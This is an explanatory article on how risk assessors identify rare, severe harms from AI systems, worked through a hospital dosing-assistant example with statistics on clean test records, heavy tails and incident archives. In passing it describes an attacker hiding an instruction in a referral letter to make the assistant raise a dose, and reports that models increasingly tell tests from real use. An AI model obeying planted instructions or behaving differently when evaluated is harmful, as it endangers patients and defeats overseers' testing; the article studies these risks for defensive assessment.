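# Identifying rare, severe consequences of AI systems in risk assessment

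## What is consequence identification, and how do rare severe outcomes get lost?

Consequence identification is the step in a risk assessment where assessors list what a system or activity could do to people, organisations or society, before they estimate how likely or severe those outcomes would be. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long done this work, and people who build and use AI systems now borrow their methods. Assessors most easily miss severe outcomes that are unlikely and have no recorded case.

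Suppose a group of hospitals buys an assistant, built on a language model, that reads a patient's record and proposes a drug, a dose and how often to give it. A doctor accepts or changes the proposal. The order then goes to the pharmacy, where software raises an alarm if the dose is far from what the hospitals usually give. Before the assistant goes live, a risk team has to work out what could go wrong.

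### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from *Risk management* (2018), the general standard better known as ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization reviewed in 2023 and kept in force. A *risk source* is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. A *hazard* is one kind of risk source. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved questions about general-purpose AI, uses the word for things with an inherent property or condition that can cause harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Other risk sources are harmless in themselves, and the survey's examples include poor data and unclear authority over a decision. In the hospitals, a model that handles newborns badly is a risk source, and so is a rota that leaves doctors and pharmacists each believing that the other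 checks the dose.

An *event* is an occurrence or a change of circumstances, or something expected that fails to happen, such as a pharmacy alarm that does not sound. A *consequence* is the outcome of an event, such as a patient receiving ten times the right dose and dying. ISO also counts good outcomes as consequences, but safety engineers care about the harmful ones. Consequences can also cascade. After one death, the hospitals might switch the assistant off overnight, even though their wards have since let go of the pharmacists who used to do its work.

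*Likelihood* is the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and in risk management it means the same as probability. *Severity* is how bad the consequence is. A *control* is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as the doctor's approval of each dose. ISO cautions that controls may not have the effect their designers assume.

### Why an omission carries through

Ziosi and colleagues divide the ISO 31000 process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. ISO calls the last stage "risk treatment", which also covers accepting a risk or passing it to someone else. The companion standard for AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023), follows ISO 31000's clause structure and adds sub-clauses. In the Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023),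 assessors identify assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences, in that order, before they assess the size and likelihood of the consequences. NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, a guide for public agencies in New South Wales, presents the assessment stages as questions, which the table below adapts to the hospitals.

| Stage | Question for the team | In the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
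| Planning | What is in scope, and how much risk is acceptable? | The team decides whether to include the pharmacy software |
| Identification | What can happen, and why? | The team lists "the assistant suggests a fatal dose" |
| Analysis | How likely is it, how bad, and do the controls work? | The team estimates how often doctors would catch the error |
| Evaluation | Is that acceptable? | The team compares the estimate with its limit |
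| Mitigation | What would reduce it? | The team adds a maximum dose that nobody can override |

Every step from the third row down uses the list made in the second row. The team records that list of identified risks in a document called a *risk register*. If an outcome is missing from the register, nobody estimates its likelihood, compares it with a limit or pays for a control. A control meant for something else may happen to stop it, but the team has no reason to check.

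Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. If the scenarios are listed in order of increasing damage, adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario back to sᵢ gives the probability of damage at least as bad as xᵢ. Plotting these totals against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. Suppose an assessment omits the most damaging scenario, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Every point on the curve is then too low by 1 in 100,000. Nobody would notice this at the mild end, where the total might be 1 in 100. At the severe end, the curve stops too early, and a reader will take the worst scenario on the list for the worst that can happen.

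Kaplan and Garrick were answering a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power. The critic worried only about scenarios missing from the list, "those you haven't thought of". They agreed that the method has this limitation but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since any alternative needs a risk analysis with the same limitation. They proposed adding a row called "other" to the list and giving it a probability. Analysts always have the evidence that nothing in that row has happened yet, and they can use Bayes' theorem to turn it into a number. Adding the row is useful because it stops an analyst from treating the list as complete. But because the row has no description, it is hard to say how much damage to enter beside it and even harder to design a control for it.

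Nuclear engineers still face this problem. In a keynote address nearly four decades later, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He argued that the incompleteness was partly a choice, because analysts knew how to do more complete assessments but didn't do them when regulations did not require it.

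ISO describes risk management as iterative, so a team can return to an earlier stage after new experience. But a missed consequence still has to be added during identification, and the team may learn of it only when the accident happens.

### Three meanings of "rare"

An outcome can be rare per use, rare per year or not yet seen, and it may be rare in one of these senses but common in another.

A failure that is rare per use can still happen often if a system is used enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If we assume that each person makes ten requests a week, a failure that occurs once in a billion requests would happen about seven times a week. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to surprise in the offshore industry, gives a similar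 example, in which an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one installation has a probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred installations.

Safety regulators more often state risk per unit of time. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. American aviation sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A probability with no time period is hard to interpret, which is why the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a time horizon to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. Stating risk per year also suits outcomes that do not become more frequent with use. For example, a faulty update could corrupt the dosing assistant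 in every hospital on the same night. This can happen no more often than updates are released, and installing the assistant in more hospitals would increase the harm without making the failure more likely.

An outcome is *unprecedented* if nobody has recorded a case of it, however likely it is. In its first week of use, the dosing assistant will have no recorded deaths, so a fatal overdose would be unprecedented even if one were nearly certain within the year. Any probability that assessors assign to such an outcome is based on little knowledge, and the number alone does not show this. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association compares a 50 percent chance of heads with a 50 percent chance of a terrorist attack. The probabilities are the same, but the first is based on a great deal of experience with coins, while the second may be based on very little.

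### Three ways to lose an outcome

Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management*, sorted extreme surprises by what people knew beforehand: events unknown to everyone, events known to somebody but not to the assessors, and events the assessors considered but judged too improbable to happen. He argued that these types call for different measures. A rare severe outcome can get lost from an assessment in three ways. The assessors may never think of it, whether or not others know about it. They may name it but strike it off the list as improbable or speculative. Or they may keep it on the list but run tests too small to show it, so the results come back clean. Each could happen with the dosing assistant.

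**Nobody imagines the outcome.** The pharmacy alarm compares every order with the usual dose, which the software recalculates each month from recent orders. Once doctors accept most of the assistant's suggestions, recent orders consist largely of those suggestions. If the suggested doses are slightly too high, the usual dose rises too and the alarm does not sound. Over a year, hundreds of patients receive too much of a drug that damages the kidneys, though no component has broken. The people who chose the assistant do not know how the pharmacy sets its alarm, and the pharmacists do not know how often doctors click "accept".

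If the team decided at the planning stage to assess the assistant alone, it had little chance of finding this. Ziosi and colleagues warn of such blind spots where one system joins another. Disasters also tend to come from combinations of failures. In its account of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association points out that a blowout is an obvious entry in any risk analysis of an oil well. But nobody had foreseen the combination of a misread pressure test, overlooked signs of fluid entering the well, a diverter that could not divert the gas and a cutting valve that failed to seal.

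A nurse on the risk team points out that the assistant also reads referral letters from outside the hospital, so someone who wanted to hurt a patient could hide an instruction in a letter to make the assistant raise the dose. Her colleagues reply that no hospital has reported such an attack. The chair calls the scenario speculative and strikes it off the list.

The chair may be right about the probability, but that judgement depends on assumptions about who can get a letter into the record, and deleting the line deletes those assumptions too. Sometimes there is a better reason for dropping an item, such as the lack of an agreed method for handling it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guidance on uncertainty, *NUREG-1855*, lists such factors under incompleteness, along with phenomena that nobody has recognised. Routinely deleting whatever lacks firm evidence would disproportionately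 remove rare, severe outcomes because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, some of the risks at the frontier of AI remain uncertain and could still be severe. If the register keeps the rejected item, with the reason and the assumptions, a later team can at least reopen the question. Whether the item is kept also depends on what laws and company policies require.

**The tests are too small.** A fatal overdose is on the list, and the team tests for it with 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The fault appears only when someone has entered a newborn's weight in grams where the system expects kilograms, which happens about once in 100,000 suggestions. The test has about a 1 percent chance of including such a case, so the team will almost certainly report a clean result. If the hospitals then ask for 2,000 suggestions a day, they should expect about seven of these errors a year, with only a doctor and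 an alarm to stop each one from reaching the patient.

Adding more cases does not always reveal a severe outcome. Natural gas can explode in the open air, but until around 1960 the accepted view, supported by experiments, was that it could not. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, the experiments had used too little gas. A cloud has to reach a certain diameter before a detonation can sustain itself, and later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. Repeating the small experiments would only have made people more confident in the wrong answer and more willing to remove explosions from the list of possible consequences. Tests of AI models can have a similar defect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release however long the testing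 lasts.

### Events without precedent

Standards for AI risk management recommend extending a short list of consequences by looking at what has already gone wrong elsewhere, interviewing experts and studying how people use a system. For general-purpose AI, however, Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem how to identify possible events systematically, including those with no historical precedent, when the record of past cases is unrepresentative. Many public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and the reported incidents may be those that drew attention rather than the most probable or the most severe. Better reporting could correct that bias, but it would still not provide a record of events that have yet to occur.

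They classify the problem as a challenge to established risk management itself and offer no solution. In older industries, risk management could rely on long operating experience. They also note that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many harms emerge only after other firms have built it into products and deployed them at scale. For example, the company that trained the dosing assistant's model may never have heard of the pharmacy alarm.

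## Why include outcomes that have never happened?

In the hospital example, the nurse's colleagues wanted to drop the hidden instruction because no hospital had reported one. When a system is about to go live, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a harm is rare, because the harm has had few or no chances to occur. A harm that has had a billion chances to occur and never has is probably very rare, but even a long record can miss the events that cause most of the damage.

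### A clean record is weak evidence

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This is the *rule of three*, and 3/n is the approximate upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate.

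The rule became known through medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can only rule out a death rate above about 3 percent.

If an AI system has no failures in 10,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between the two.

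In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how often a system with a known failure rate would pass a test without a single failure. The column for 520 tests matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts.

| True failure rate | Clean result in 520 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
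| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

In the top row, one prompt in 100 causes harm. A clean run of 520 prompts would then be very unlikely, so it is strong evidence against a rate that high. For this reason, Kaur objects to critics who call safety benchmarks worthless. A clean record is weak evidence only about failures that are rare relative to the number of tests, but those are the failures this section is about.

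The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Testers often write many variants of the same prompt, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well too. If 10,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they carry only about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts, by Kaur's approximation. The bound would then be about 10 in 10,000 instead of 3.

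A mismatch between the test and real use is worse, because then the test result sets no limit on the failure rate after release. The hospitals could test a million ordinary referral letters and learn nothing about how the system handles a letter with a hidden instruction. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

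The calculation so far has concerned a failure that somebody has already named. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a type of failure that testers have not seen before. The method is adapted from one for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets belongs to a new species. A developer can check the bound after every test and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the statistical guarantee. The test inputs must come from the same distribution as real use, or differ from it in a known way. The method also ignores severity, so an unseen failure that would kill someone counts the same as an equally likely one that would garble a reply.

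Treating an upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an older dosing system has a known rate of one serious error in 100,000 suggestions, and a new one has made none in 10,000. The new system's upper bound is 3 in 10,000, thirty times the old system's rate, so a hospital that compared these figures would keep the old system even if the new one were much safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can lead to worse decisions and recommends using whatever else is known about the system. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding the bounds for separate harms also gives too high a bound on their total. If none of ten harms appeared in 10,000 tests, their separate bounds add up to 30 in 10,000, but because the tests produced none of the ten, the bound on their total is only 3 in 10,000.

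### Scale makes rare failures expected

If a system fails with probability p per use, the expected number of failures in N uses is N × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the expected number of failures in a million uses is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Over three million uses, that chance rises to 95 percent, which is the rule of three applied in reverse. At 2,000 suggestions a day, the hospitals' assistant would reach a million suggestions in about 16 months.

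The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn test results into expected failures under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds prompts that the model should have refused but did not, and the broadest adds gibberish. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1 percent of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce 61,000 gibberish answers, few of which anyone would call severe failures. An assessor who wants the expected number of deaths needs the probability of a death per use, which is much smaller and harder to measure.

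The 63 percent figure also assumes that failures happen independently, and they may not when many organisations rely on one model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that this troubles insurers because, if the model fails, every insured firm that uses it has a claim at the same time. Two systems could each cause one death a year on average, but in different ways. In the first, the deaths are independent accidents, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 63 percent. In the second, a faulty update kills a thousand people in one night about once in a thousand years, so the chance of no deaths in a given year is 99.9 percent.

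### A few events can carry most of the loss

For some kinds of accident, the total harm comes from many events of similar size. AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* gives the example of shark attacks. A shark can usually attack only a few people, so even the worst attacks make up a small share of all deaths and injuries. Forest fires are different because they can spread from tree to tree, and the few largest may destroy more forest than all the rest.

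The Pareto distribution is a common model for losses like those from fires. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and the exponent α sets how quickly larger losses become less likely. If α is greater than 1, the worst fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total loss. With α = 1.2, the worst 1 percent of events account for 0.01^(1/6), or about 46 percent. In an exponential distribution, where the probability of large losses falls much faster, the worst 1 percent would account for less than 6 percent.

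When losses are heavy-tailed, most short records make the risk look smaller than it is, and a few exaggerate it. Suppose an archive holds 50 incidents whose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. There is a 60 percent chance that none of them belongs to the worst 1 percent, and in that case the average loss in the archive is typically a little over half the true average. If the archive does contain one of these extreme incidents, its average may be far too high.

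Whether AI losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution is unknown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds signs that incidents per use are falling while the largest losses per incident are rising, and cites a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits. It concludes only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control extreme risks. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows only in theory how sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour could produce heavy-tailed outcomes. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says there are too few historical losses from AI catastrophes to measure how strongly extreme losses cluster, so analysts have to borrow figures from events such as cloud outages.

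The exponent of 1.2 is therefore an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. The worst 1 percent of events would carry 10 percent of the total loss with an exponent of 2 and about 80 percent with an exponent of 1.05. An assessor without data can still ask whether one event could spread. For example, a bad update to the dosing assistant reaches every hospital that installs it, while a single bad suggestion harms one patient.

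### The worst case so far is not a ceiling

People often assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The writer Nassim Taleb named this the Lucretius problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) applies the idea to the most advanced AI systems and proposes that insurers quantify hypothetical catastrophes.

Even if the risk stays the same from year to year, a loss can exceed all previous ones. The worst loss in eleven years is then equally likely to occur in any of them, so after ten years of data, the eleventh year has a 1 in 11 chance of setting a new record. The chance that the next ten years contain a new record is 50 percent. With the Pareto distribution above, the first loss to exceed the old record would be six times as large on average, although half the time it would be less than 1.8 times as large.

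The past is an even poorer guide when a technology is changing, because the record comes from older systems that could do less and were connected to fewer important things. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the largest harms might keep growing, or that very bad events short of the worst might become more likely. They argue that nobody can even list all the frontier AI events that need a probability. They contrast this with new medicines. A drug may damage the liver more often than its makers expect, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is.

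Harm can still have a limit. A shark's mouth limits the harm from a shark attack, and an assistant that can only propose doses in three hospitals cannot overdose a patient in a fourth. In both cases the limit comes from how the thing works, and an assessor can check it. If the hospitals later let the assistant share its suggestions with a national prescribing service, the assistant's limit no longer holds, even though the accident record has not changed.

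### The estimate may rest on a flawed argument

Sometimes assessors drop an outcome because an expert has calculated that it is practically impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

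P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, so they allow only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. They think the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and give it a one in a thousand chance in that case. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This makes the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed.

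One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical papers that estimated journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three ways an argument can fail. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The background theory can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that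 radioactive decay heats it from within.

The main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the estimate. The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the collider had run for five years. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Correcting for this gave a lower bound than before, less than one in a trillion per year.

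An error could leave the true probability far above the estimate but only slightly below it, because, as Ord and colleagues point out, a number so close to zero has almost no room to fall. But the size of the correction depends on P(X | not A), the probability one would give X without the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery. If a billion people each hold one ticket, the chance that Bob wins is one in a billion. Doubts about how the lottery works give no reason to raise it, since nothing ever favoured Bob over anyone else. An election forecast that gives one side a 999,999,999 in a billion chance is different, because if that model is broken, the probability should move back towards 50 percent.

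The hospitals' case is closer to the election. Suppose the vendor says that a fatal overdose needs three failures: the assistant proposes the dose, the doctor misses it and the alarm stays silent. If each failure happens independently once in a thousand times, the chance of a fatal overdose is one in a billion. But the alarm learns what is normal from doses that the assistant proposed, so the failures may not be independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that they tend to occur together, and a fatal overdose would then follow one suggestion in 100,000, this possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the vendor's figure. There is also little reason to think overdoses would be very unlikely if the vendor's argument fails, since studies that Ord and colleagues cite imply that hospitals get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of administrations.

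A more extreme estimate has the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's assumptions. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Mangano's published analysis of black holes takes a similar approach without giving a probability. It argues that they would decay, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter.

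### The list of conceivable harms has no end

Somebody can always think of another harm to add to the register, so a team that tried to include them all would never finish. Carpenter and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every pathway to catastrophe.

A team can keep the list of unprecedented outcomes manageable by requiring a causal pathway for each one. Whoever proposes an outcome has to say what starts it, what happens next, which controls would have to fail and who gets hurt. For example, an attacker sends a hospital a letter containing a hidden instruction, a clerk adds it to the patient's record, the AI assistant reads it and raises the dose, the doctor accepts the change, and the alarm fails to sound. "The assistant turns against the hospital" would not qualify until someone supplied the steps. The team can also set a time limit in advance and combine pathways that end in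 the same consequence.

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers already have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues quote one request for such an estimate, which describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. Insurers can work out what this attack would cost them without having to imagine every possible attack.

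Requiring a pathway keeps out idle speculation, but it also excludes harms whose mechanism nobody yet understands. The designers of Castle Bravo could not have described the reaction that more than doubled its yield, because they did not know it mattered. No list of harms can therefore be assumed complete, and a register still needs something like Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other", but this is no reason to leave out a harm that someone can already describe.

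### Tiny probabilities of vast harms could dominate every decision

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in comments to the American standards agency NIST, recommended defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence, so that severe events could rank as important even when unlikely. Critics worry that if someone claims a large enough harm, the product will be large however small the probability. Philosophers call an extreme version *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance that it is true seems to justify handing over your wallet. Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describes the broader worry as one of "fanaticism or recklessness", in which people make real sacrifices because of speculative stories.

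Ord and colleagues address a version of this objection, which is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. When someone can state a pathway to the harm, the possibilities no longer cancel out, which is another reason to ask for a pathway.

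*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers another reply, which is that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. But experts dispute those probabilities, and the reply doesn't apply to an outcome to which nobody has given a serious probability.

The size of the possible harm also matters. A one in 10¹⁵ chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 0.000008 expected deaths, which is too few to dominate an assessment. Probabilities that small dominate only when the stakes have no practical limit, for instance when an assessor counts everyone who might live in the future. A hospital can therefore dismiss the problem, but Ord and colleagues cannot do so on these grounds, because they think the loss of future generations may be the largest part of a global catastrophe.

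A made-up probability of one in a million is more troublesome. Multiplied by eight billion lives, it gives 8,000 expected deaths, enough to outweigh everything else on the hospitals' register. Insisting that the harm is very unlikely does not settle the matter either. The blog post *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argues that a 99 percent chance that nothing is at stake has little effect on the expected value if the stakes in the remaining 1 percent are large enough, unless something equally large cancels them. The objection therefore applies to any assessment that ranks outcomes by multiplying unsupported probabilities, but not to listing those outcomes. A team can record the pathway, write "no supported estimate" beside it, and decide separately whether a cheap control is worthwhile.

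### Speculation can crowd out harms already occurring

When the hospitals' risk team spends time on hidden instructions, it has less time for patients who are receiving wrong doses this week and whom it knows how to help.

Some of the work to prevent outcomes that have never happened also reduces harms that already occur. A maximum dose that nobody can override protects patients from typing errors as well as attackers. Baum, who asked NIST to include catastrophic risks, also wanted it to put the significant harms that AI already causes to society "front and center". But the overlap is partial. Studying how an attacker might get a letter into the record will do little for patients whose doctors are too tired to read the assistant's suggestions.

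This objection is still a reason to limit the time spent on unprecedented outcomes. The arithmetic above doesn't establish what share of a team's time they deserve, and a team with patients in immediate danger may reasonably spend almost all its time on those patients. Setting the share in advance at least makes the tradeoff explicit. It also reserves a few hours for harms that nobody complains about because they have no victims yet.

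## What can records of past AI incidents show?

A risk team with a few hours to spend on harms outside its own experience can start with three public archives that collect cases of harm from AI systems. An assessor can copy outcomes from them onto a risk register, as long as she remembers that most of the cases come from the news. She can also use the cases to reason about outcomes that the archives do not yet contain.

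### The archives and how cases get in

The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors decide which to include. The archive held 962 incidents in March 2025, when Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded it for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and its incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. A small group supplies much of the material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions in spring 2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they come across by chance.

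The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public and reviews them by hand. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined it with the AI Incident Database, removed duplicates and found 2,872 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

The third archive is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It takes its cases from news articles, not submissions. Software groups articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. The OECD uses "hazard" to mean an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is closer to a near miss than to what an engineer calls a hazard. The monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December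 2026.

That figure includes duplicates, because the software compares articles over a rolling window of four days, and a newspaper that returns to a story a month later can create a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues found that it also includes trend stories and general warnings that describe no particular event. Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the entries where an AI system had contributed to actual harm, merged the duplicates and were left with 6,129 incidents that the other two archives did not have.

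### How severe harms drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's route into an archive as a funnel with six filters. The table gives an example, for each filter, of a severe harm in a hospital that the filter would keep out of the archive.

| Filter | What has to happen | A severe harm that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | Slightly high doses damage hundreds of kidneys, and each patient looks like an ordinary case |
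| Attribution | Somebody recognises that an AI system played a part | A patient dies of an overdose, and the hospital blames a typing error |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | The vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone asks for them |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The hospital settles with the family on condition that they keep quiet |
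| Capture | The archive picks up the report | Only a small newspaper in a minority language covers the death |
| Scope | The report fits the archive's definition | Pharmacists slowly lose the skill to check doses, and no single event marks the loss |

A case must pass all six filters to reach the archive, so the chances of passing each one multiply. A harm with a 90 percent chance at each filter has a 53 percent chance of reaching the archive, while a harm with a 50 percent chance at each has only a 1.6 percent chance. If the two harms were equally common, the archive would hold about 34 cases of the first for every case of the second.

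Incident records are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and complain publicly. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They consider slow harm that many people share the least likely to be recorded, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where no journalist reports it. They place terrorism-related incidents in between, because governments may suppress reports of them for national security reasons.

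Some gaps in the archives are therefore stronger evidence than others. If a faulty AI system had killed a thousand people in one night, the archives would almost certainly include it. The absence of such an incident is good evidence that it has not happened, though not that it can't. The absence of kidney damage from slightly high doses is hardly evidence that such damage has not happened.

AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that harms which build up over months or years are unlikely to appear under such a definition. Incident records also contain few warnings from before a system's release. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, classified only 2 percent of them as occurring before deployment.

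Editors can recover some of the incidents that the capture filter removes. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of faked election videos led him to search Kosovo's local press and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo. Most countries have not been searched this way, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

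### Why the number of cases is a poor guide to risk

A rising count of incidents can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for one harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who sought support about suicide or self-harm. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

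The researchers then made an estimate from other sources, combining user numbers with OpenAI's published figures on how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning and how often its models responded badly. They estimated that about 2.4 million conversations went wrong in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent while the total harm grew.

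These numbers are rough, since they assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. The researchers' model gave only a 59 percent probability that harm per conversation was falling while use rose. But the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of 100,000 or more for the handful of archive entries to come close to the number of events. Most of these conversations presumably never led to an injury that a journalist could report.

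### What recorded cases add to a register

Even when an archive includes an incident, the company responsible may not treat that kind of harm as one of its risks. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for evidence in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. They matched 9,001 incidents from the three archives with 18,229 filings from 328 companies, using 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

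In half of those 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type for 67 percent of system failures, which include errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In one incident without such disclosure, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

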